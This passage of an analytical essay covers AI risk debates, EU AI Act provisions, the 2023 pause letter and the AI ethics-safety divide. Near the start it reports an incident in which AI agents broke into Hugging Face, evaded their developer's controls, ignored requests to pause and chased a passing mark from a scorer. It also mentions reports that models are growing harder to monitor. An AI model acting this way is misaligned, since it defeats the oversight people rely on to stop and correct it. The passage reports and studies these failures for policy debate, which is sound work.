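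One objection to this reading is that people could still stop the agents, and did so once they knew about them. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that there was anything to stop. The agents were also clumsy. They misunderstood the scorer, got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. There is no evidence that they had any goal beyond a passing mark. If they had only learned a bad habit in training, better training might remove it. Bostrom's supporters can reply that training rewarded the habit because it worked, and that it will keep working.

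The three readings are mostly compatible. The remaining disagreement is about whether the controls that would have stopped these agents would also stop much more capable ones, and an incident involving models from July 2026 provides little evidence about that.

### How hypothetical is superintelligence?

When Hagendorff called general AI "purely speculative" in 2020, no system could have carried out an attack like this one. By late 2026, AI systems were also being credited with research. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, says unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In October, OpenAI published 722 of its model's manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes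 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the company warned the others could contain errors. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet verified the proof, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

If even some of these results hold up, machines are already better than nearly everyone in one demanding field, mathematics. That makes the first step of the argument much more plausible than it was in 2010, when Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The results are weaker evidence for the later steps, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing an idea for a better chip or a new drug takes time and equipment. Thorstad's objection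 relies on slow stages like these.

Forecasts are a poor guide to the rest. Chalmers collected several older ones, and later surveys have gathered forecasts from hundreds or thousands of researchers.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human between 2005 and 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 (he later withdrew it) | An intelligence explosion by 2021 |
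| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI probably before 2100, but surprising before 2040 |
| Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom, published in 2016 | An even chance of human-level AI by 2040–50 |

The enthusiasts' forecasts were too early, though Chalmers's may prove too late. The larger problem is that forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this happening by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which ought to be nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

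Experts still disagreed about superintelligence in 2026. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in November that it "is arriving". He runs a laboratory devoted to building superintelligence, so his forecast also helps advertise the laboratory's work, though it could still be right. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to such warnings that there is no risk of superintelligence coming, and that the danger is the people who control the software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls it an open question whether AI is on course for general intelligence.

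Superintelligence and a permanent loss of control are therefore still hypothetical, but AI systems that pursue a goal by means their makers have forbidden no longer are. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very great damage without superintelligence. The *Breakthrough Journal* agrees that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and argues that extinction is the wrong standard in any case. It cites a 2025 RAND study that did not count nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, though a war could still kill hundreds of millions.

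### Calls to slow down or prohibit development

In October 2025, nine months before the break-in, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton was among the first to sign.

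The incident drew people inside the industry into the argument. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. In late September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to let outside evaluators work in their laboratories.

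*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) records that governments also took up the subject that month. A UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls to pace AI development but wanted binding measures. He proposed licences for developers, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself.

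Others want to stop work on superintelligence altogether. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a government department. After Wang's post in November, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority in Congress to act. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had asked the industry to leave its "default path" without offering to slow down Meta.

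One argument against delaying superintelligence is that people would lose its benefits. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, so if superintelligence could cure it, a five-year delay would lead to up to 3 million deaths in the United States alone. Thayer wants a cure too, but his proposal weakens this argument. He thinks developers should devote at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serving users instead of racing to build machines that improve themselves, and that this could cure cancer within a few years. If he is right, patients do not need superintelligence for a cure, and banning only superintelligence would harm them much less.

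Opponents also argue that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence first. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If it would obey whoever built it, being second could be disastrous, for the reasons Forethought gives about exclusive access, but if nobody could control it, winning the race would be no better than losing it. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, adds that China also worries about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an agreement. But each side would have to trust the other's promise or be able to check it, and checking would be harder than it is for missiles because software is easier to hide.

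The evidence from July supports slower development and independent inspection more directly than a ban. OpenAI could have prevented the attack with safeguards it already had. Supporters of a ban would say this is the reason to act early, since a superintelligence might not give people time to find out which safeguard was missing. They rely on the later steps of the argument, which nobody can test safely.

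Either policy would need a way to tell when a system is becoming too capable. A law against superintelligence has to apply before anyone builds it, so regulators would need tests like ExploitGym, which measure what unfinished models can do with some of their safeguards off.

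## The EU AI Act, a law that separates the strands

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers most of data ethics and loss of control over AI, but not warfare, and economic power falls mainly under other laws. The Act already requires developers to test the largest AI models for dangerous abilities, although it does not prohibit superintelligence or mention it by name.

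The Act's duties fall on providers, who develop AI, and on deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a company that develops a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it.

### Prohibited and high-risk uses

Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they include manipulative techniques, social scoring, indiscriminate collection of facial images, and reading people's emotions at work or in schools. The article also bans predicting a person's crimes solely from a personality profile, and it allows the police to use live facial recognition in public places only in certain cases. The limits on facial recognition restrict what a government can learn about its citizens, so this part of the Act also concerns political power.

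Since 2 December 2026, Article 5's ban has also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if the tool is meant to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate, but not merely because the tool can produce them. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

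High-risk systems are legal but carry duties. Article 6 covers AI in certain products, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I), and a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). The list includes most of the standard cases of data ethics, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and the courts. A European COMPAS would probably be high-risk rather than prohibited, because it uses a defendant's criminal record as well as a profile.

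Providers of these systems must manage risks (Article 9), check their data for bias (Article 10), build in record-keeping (Article 12), explain the system to deployers (Article 13) and make human oversight possible (Article 14). Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it, which is roughly what Loomis wanted in Wisconsin.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when no other data would do. This is a sensible exception to privacy rules, since comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

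| Part of the Act | Applies from | Highest fine (whichever amount is larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with two more bans from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
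| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

In December 2026 the Commission can therefore already enforce rules against loss of control, while the rules on hiring and credit scoring will not apply for another year. This order has more to do with administration than with moral priorities. One office in Brussels supervises the few companies that develop the largest models. The high-risk rules need technical standards and authorities in 27 countries, and both were late.

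### General-purpose models and loss of control

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm, to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

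Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second would reach this total in about 29 days. Such a threshold is useful because a company can estimate the number of calculations before anyone knows what the model can do.

The threshold is a rough guide, however. OpenAI's agents achieved much of what they did in July 2026 by sharing their findings, and the computing they used while running does not count towards the training total. The European Commission can change the threshold and also designate models below it. It says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

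A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can meet these duties. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that the Code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which is close to the second step of the argument about superintelligence. A company may continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself.

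### Screening job applicants

If a company trains a model beyond the threshold and sells it across Europe, the duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of who its customers are. The Act's other rules depend on how people use the model.

A recruitment firm builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, which makes the tool high-risk under Annex III. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance is based on how much a system actually influences a decision, so the tool would not necessarily stop being high-risk if a recruiter formally made the decision. Workday's defence in *Mobley*, that its customers make the decisions, would be less useful under the Act.

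But the firm would do its own assessment of the tool, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require an outside assessor. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but it applies mainly to public bodies, banks and insurers, and exempts most private employers. Assessments under the Act also cover each system separately, so if ten employers used this tool, nobody would have to find out which applicants all ten had rejected.

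The postponement could last much longer than a year for some applicants. If the tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the firm can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until the tool's design changes significantly. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. In the meantime, applicants have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

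### Proposing military targets

If an army builds the same model into a program that proposes targets, the Act doesn't apply to the program. Article 2(3), as reproduced in *Article 2* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The army has no duty under the Act to keep records or arrange human oversight, though a firm that sells CV-screening software will have both duties.

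The Act excludes military AI for reasons other than how dangerous it is. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, one reason is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. Another is that international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. The law of war already governs attacks, and governments are negotiating separately about autonomous weapons.

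The argument from the law of war explains only part of the exclusion. An intelligence service that profiles its own citizens in peacetime is not fighting a war, so only the division of powers explains why the Act does not cover it. That explanation is disputed. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces the clause to the final stage of negotiations and argues that it contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applies when a state orders phone companies to hand over data for national security.

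Data protection law therefore still limits many security uses. According to Verfassungsblog, however, that law does not cover systems that process no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. People on a target list in a foreign war would usually be outside the EU.

Critics also worry about systems with both civilian and military uses. A company could develop surveillance software for an intelligence service without any of the Act's checks, and the police might later adopt it. Under recital 24, however, the Act applies as soon as anyone uses such software for another purpose, even temporarily, and a product sold for both purposes must comply from the start. This closes the gap in law, but a regulator first has to learn of the new use, and national security is often hard to distinguish from ordinary public security.

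The reply doesn't help when software moves from civilian to military use. An army can buy a program that meets every civilian requirement, and the Act then doesn't cover the program's military use. The paperwork for those requirements would not show whether the program can distinguish combatants from civilians. The company in Paris would still have duties under Article 55, since the exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. But those duties concern risks from the model as a whole, so meeting them could not establish whether a particular attack was lawful.

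The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, also left defence out of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, while Article 3(2) lets states exempt national security on the understanding that they still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The exemption in Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition.

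These two exclusions reflect limits that both organisations had long before they wrote rules for AI. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute kept it out of defence, and the EU's treaties reserved national security for its members. The exclusions therefore don't show that war belongs to a separate field of ethics.

### Strengthening a dominant company

Suppose the company in Paris also owns Europe's most popular search engine, and the model's answers favour its own travel agency. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the company to tell users when they are dealing with a machine, but the Act doesn't limit the company's market share. The Code of Practice mentions the concentration of power as a further risk to consider, but it isn't one of the four that every signatory must assess.

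Competition law is more useful here. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company from abusing a dominant position, but not from having one. The Commission has to define the market and prove the abuse, which can take many years. In 2010 it began investigating how Google favoured its own shopping service, and Google's last appeal failed in 2024.

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 is partly a response to such delays. It sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has a market value of at least €75 billion and, for three years, has run a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above those of competitors (Article 6(5)) or combine personal data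 from different services without consent (Article 5(2)). Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than for any breach of the AI Act.

These duties follow from a company's position, whether or not it has behaved badly. That is closer to Lazar's view of power than anything in the AI Act. But the Digital Markets Act is meant to keep markets open and fair, and it does not address whether a private company should hold so much power. It also applies only to listed services, such as search engines, app stores, virtual assistants and cloud computing. General-purpose models are not on the list, so a company that supplied the same model to every hiring vendor but ran none of the listed services could fall outside the Act.

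### Running inside a laboratory

If the company keeps its next model for itself and lets thousands of copies write code and run experiments with hardly anyone watching, it is uncertain whether the AI Act applies at all. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides.

Several provisions support an exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is released or put to use, and Article 2(6) excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. Under recital 97, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

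On the other side, Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model also counts as on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. On this reading, the company's coding agents would come under the Act as soon as its European staff started using them.

The exemption for scientific research would then be narrow. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes research done under controlled conditions using less than a tonne of a substance a year from work on products and production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception could be exempt, but thousands of agents improving a company's next product would not be. The comparison has limits, because some purely scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous.

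The broader reading fits the Code better, because it would be odd to treat the automation of AI research as a source of systemic risk and then exempt the models most likely to automate it. Still, a company that never releases its model could reasonably argue that the exception for internal processes applies. A company that plans to release its model has duties even before release, because providers must also assess systemic risks during development.

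This matters for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because most were test copies of a model not meant for release. If they also ran entirely outside Europe, OpenAI would have three separate reasons to claim that the Act did not cover them. Its claim would be weaker for the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product.

Other rules are clearer about internal use. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The Council of Europe's convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test that might spread to another company's servers could arguably fall outside that exemption.

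### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

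The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, as well as about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

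Asking questions is the mildest of the Commission's powers. An open letter that Uuk describes, from three campaign groups and supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged it to go further, if necessary by fining companies and removing models from the market. The letter also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing they used. This is a serious weakness because the law uses the amount of computing to decide which models need the closest attention.

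The Digital Omnibus calls for more staff and lets the AI Office enter business premises, copy records and question employees. But these powers concern the AI systems the office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and they cover only premises in the EU. If a company trains and tests its models in California, European officials still have to rely largely on the documents and access it gives them.

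## The 2023 pause letter and the two research communities

EU legislators dealt with biased hiring software and loss of control over AI in a single law, but the researchers who study these problems mostly belong to different groups, which have argued for years over which one deserves attention. The AI ethics community works on fairness and harms that are already happening, while the AI safety community works on keeping advanced systems reliably under control. In 2022, Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* described them as camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Ethics researchers thought the safety camp was ignoring real problems in favour of ones that might never arise. Many safety researchers regarded much of the ethics work at large AI companies as public relations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly agreed with the ethics researchers, writing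 that some people who work on long-term policy tend to ignore or minimise the immediate harms of AI.

### A request for six months

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute turned this disagreement into a dispute about policy. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already in use.

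The signatories asked whether machines should be allowed to fill the media with propaganda, take over every job, or one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with disruption to democracy. The first work they cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The second was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

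The four critics rejected the letter within days, in a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with several recommendations, such as watermarking, and pointed out that they had made some of them two years earlier. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to imaginary dangers and away from three real ones: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They blamed this focus on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, which they consider a dangerous ideology. They also objected that describing software as a mind shifts responsibility from its builders to the product. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people most affected, such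 as migrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers.

The critics exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. The signatories had asked about propaganda and insisted that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a phrase the critics quoted with approval. However, the letter did not mention bias, low-paid workers or copied data, and neither side mentioned weapons. Both sides thought a few companies were deciding too much, so they agreed more about power than the tone of the exchange suggests.

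Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports a more practical objection from Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face. She thought it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A moratorium is hard to enforce without a test for that, and the EU's later computing threshold is one possible test.

The laboratories did not pause. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace and that Musk soon started his own AI company. If the letter did any harm, it was probably by influencing what people paid attention to, as its critics feared.

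### The distraction argument in four steps

The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms spread well beyond the four critics. The article *Big bang, low bar* describes and disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A more recent opinion piece in ITWeb, a technology news site, warns that a focus on superintelligence could divert attention from insecure products, surveillance, concentrated power, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

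Most versions leave some of the reasoning unstated. In full, the argument is roughly this:

1. People have limited attention, money and political effort to spend on the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings about existential risk use up some of what would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms are real and serious, whereas existential risk is speculative.
4. Therefore people should say and do less about existential risk.

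The first premise is plainly true of a regulator with a fixed number of staff, such as the European Commission's small unit for evaluating models. It is less obviously true of society as a whole, because a new worry can bring in people and donors who would otherwise have spent no time or money on AI.

The third premise was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, agents that evade their developers' controls have been a present harm as well as a possible future one. The ITWeb writer replies that such incidents reveal excessive permissions and poor supervision, not superintelligence. That may be right, but much of safety researchers' work is on better supervision of AI agents.

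Even if existential risk is speculative, an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* rejects the claims about existential risk from AI but agrees with the safety community that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation for a pandemic would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Governments did not spend that much before Covid-19, and even afterward they funded only a fraction of what was needed. If voters reward relief more than preparation, as the essay suggests, warnings about future disasters may often be too weak to divert money from other causes.

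The second premise is a factual claim about how attention works, so researchers can test at least part of it.

### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about bias?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

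Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted p-value |
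|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

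A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Some results will look significant by chance in that many tests, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Only one of the seven changes is a decrease, and it just misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, but that experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a decrease in Britain. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

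This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger on a separate scale, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Newspapers have to choose what to print, and comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about bias. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the dangers, sign a petition and say which AI policies they supported. Those answers would be closer to the choices that matter in politics, but the main article concentrates on the ratings.

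A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't establish this, because Gebru and her colleagues were worried about what regulators and companies would do, as well as about public opinion.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, gives another reason to doubt that talk of extinction distracts the public from other worries. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If this is right, the safety community's choice of message in 2023 risked hurting its own cause more than the ethics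 community's.

### Funding, legislation and company priorities

Public concern is only part of the second premise. Officials and executives could neglect present harms even if voters cared about them as much as ever. I know of no experiment on this, and the available evidence is indirect.

*Big bang, low bar* records that existential risk came up at the White House and Downing Street in 2023, and that Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, complain that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics leaves out catastrophic risks. These omissions are weak evidence of distraction, because the people who wrote about safety might not otherwise have written about bias.

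The EU's rules on the largest models took effect before its rules on hiring and credit scoring, but mostly for administrative reasons, so its legislation is a weaker example than it first appears. In the United States, concern about extinction probably did not lead to President Trump's order against disparate impact, since he has also rejected international rules on AI.

Both communities may be losing more to opponents of regulation than to each other. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a political fund called Leading the Future, whose founders include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund supports candidates who favour AI and opposes those who want to regulate it. It could target a candidate who proposed bias audits as easily as one who proposed a limit on training.

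The distraction argument is more plausible for companies, which choose their own priorities and can gain from talking about the distant future. The ITWeb writer suggests that firms promising extraordinary abilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on their own regulation. They would then influence which risks officials consider without writing any rules. Determining whether one budget has grown at the other's expense would require figures over several years for what companies spend on fairness and on safety, and what they would have spent otherwise.

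### The complaint that ethics gives engineers little to use

Safety researchers, in turn, complain that much criticism of present harms is about whole social systems, and that engineers cannot turn it into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. A demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be morally right without giving a programmer anything specific to implement.

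The dispute over COMPAS is a counterexample, since it was about error rates that a developer can change by moving a cut-off. The four critics' demand for information about training data was specific enough for a legislature to use, and the EU now requires a summary of that data. But the pause letter's standard, that systems should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", leaves engineers a great deal to work out.

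The complaint is fairer when the problem is power, because no change to a hiring model can give its vendor the authority to decide who works. That is a reason to take the problem to legislators, but it doesn't make the criticism useless.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied how far the quarrel affects ordinary research. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and safety. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

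The keywords also determined each paper's label. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in a similar way, based on all of that author's papers, and mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community.

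A small example shows what this measures. Ida, Jonas and Karim write only about safety, and each has written with the other two. Lena, Marco and Nadia write only about ethics. Lena has written with Marco, and Marco with Nadia. Karim and Lena once wrote a paper together. Of the six pairs of co-authors, five are within a group, or 83 per cent. If people chose partners at random, the expected figure would be 40 per cent, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs are within a group. Every chain of co-authors from one group to the other passes through both Karim and Lena, so if Karim left the field, the groups would be separate.

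If we add Omar, who writes about both subjects and has worked with all six, there are 12 pairs who have worked together, and everyone is at most two steps from everyone else. Only 5 of the 12 pairs, or 42 per cent, join people with the same label. If we leave Omar out because he belongs to neither group, the figure is still 83 per cent.

Roytburg and Miller seem to have left people with mixed labels, like Omar, out of their main figure, which is that 83.1 per cent of all collaborations were within one group. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were within their own group. These percentages fit the main figure almost exactly if the count includes only collaborations between people with pure labels. Out of 100 such collaborations, about 47 would be within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. But 2,328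 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, were mixed, so the main figure probably describes less than half of the people who publish regularly on these subjects.

The remaining authors are more separated than chance would explain. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, random pairing would put only about half of collaborations within a group. The mixed label is also broad, since someone with nine safety papers and a tenth that uses a single ethics keyword would count as mixed. Some of the 51 per cent may therefore do very little to connect the communities.

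### How fragile are the links?

Roytburg and Miller state in their summary that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities. Their detailed results, however, are for authors rather than papers, and show that the best-connected 5 per cent, about 230 people, were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers.

A comparison in the same results suggests that most of this concentration comes from the general structure of academic work, rather than from the field depending on a few go-betweens. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so that they no longer meant anything, the top 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains. A few people with large research groups have very many co-authors, so they appear on many chains whatever the labels.

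Their measure of distance also shows a less dramatic divide. A chain of co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps. The expected share with shuffled labels was 21.5 per cent, so the two communities are further apart than chance would make them. But the share was only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

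### War and power in the keyword lists

In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keyword list found 91 per cent of the safety papers but also matched 41 per cent of the other papers. The ethics list found 80 per cent of the ethics papers and wrongly matched 56 per cent of the others. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and it agreed with human judges about which papers to include in more than 90 per cent of a sample. But the labels still came from the keywords. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a study of how banks explain refused loans could count partly as safety research.

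The study has no separate category for warfare or power. "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" are safety keywords, while "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, is an ethics keyword. "Power asymmetry" is on the ethics list next to terms about privacy. The study therefore cannot show whether people who work on weapons or monopolies form their own communities.

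It would probably miss many of them anyway. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers put online before peer review), partly to avoid counting the same work twice. They also left out journals, where philosophers publish much of their work on autonomous weapons, and reports, such as those from Forethought and METR. Even a complete count of co-authors would describe how researchers work rather than what their subjects have in common. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't mean they need different medical ethics.

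### Attempts to bring the two sides together

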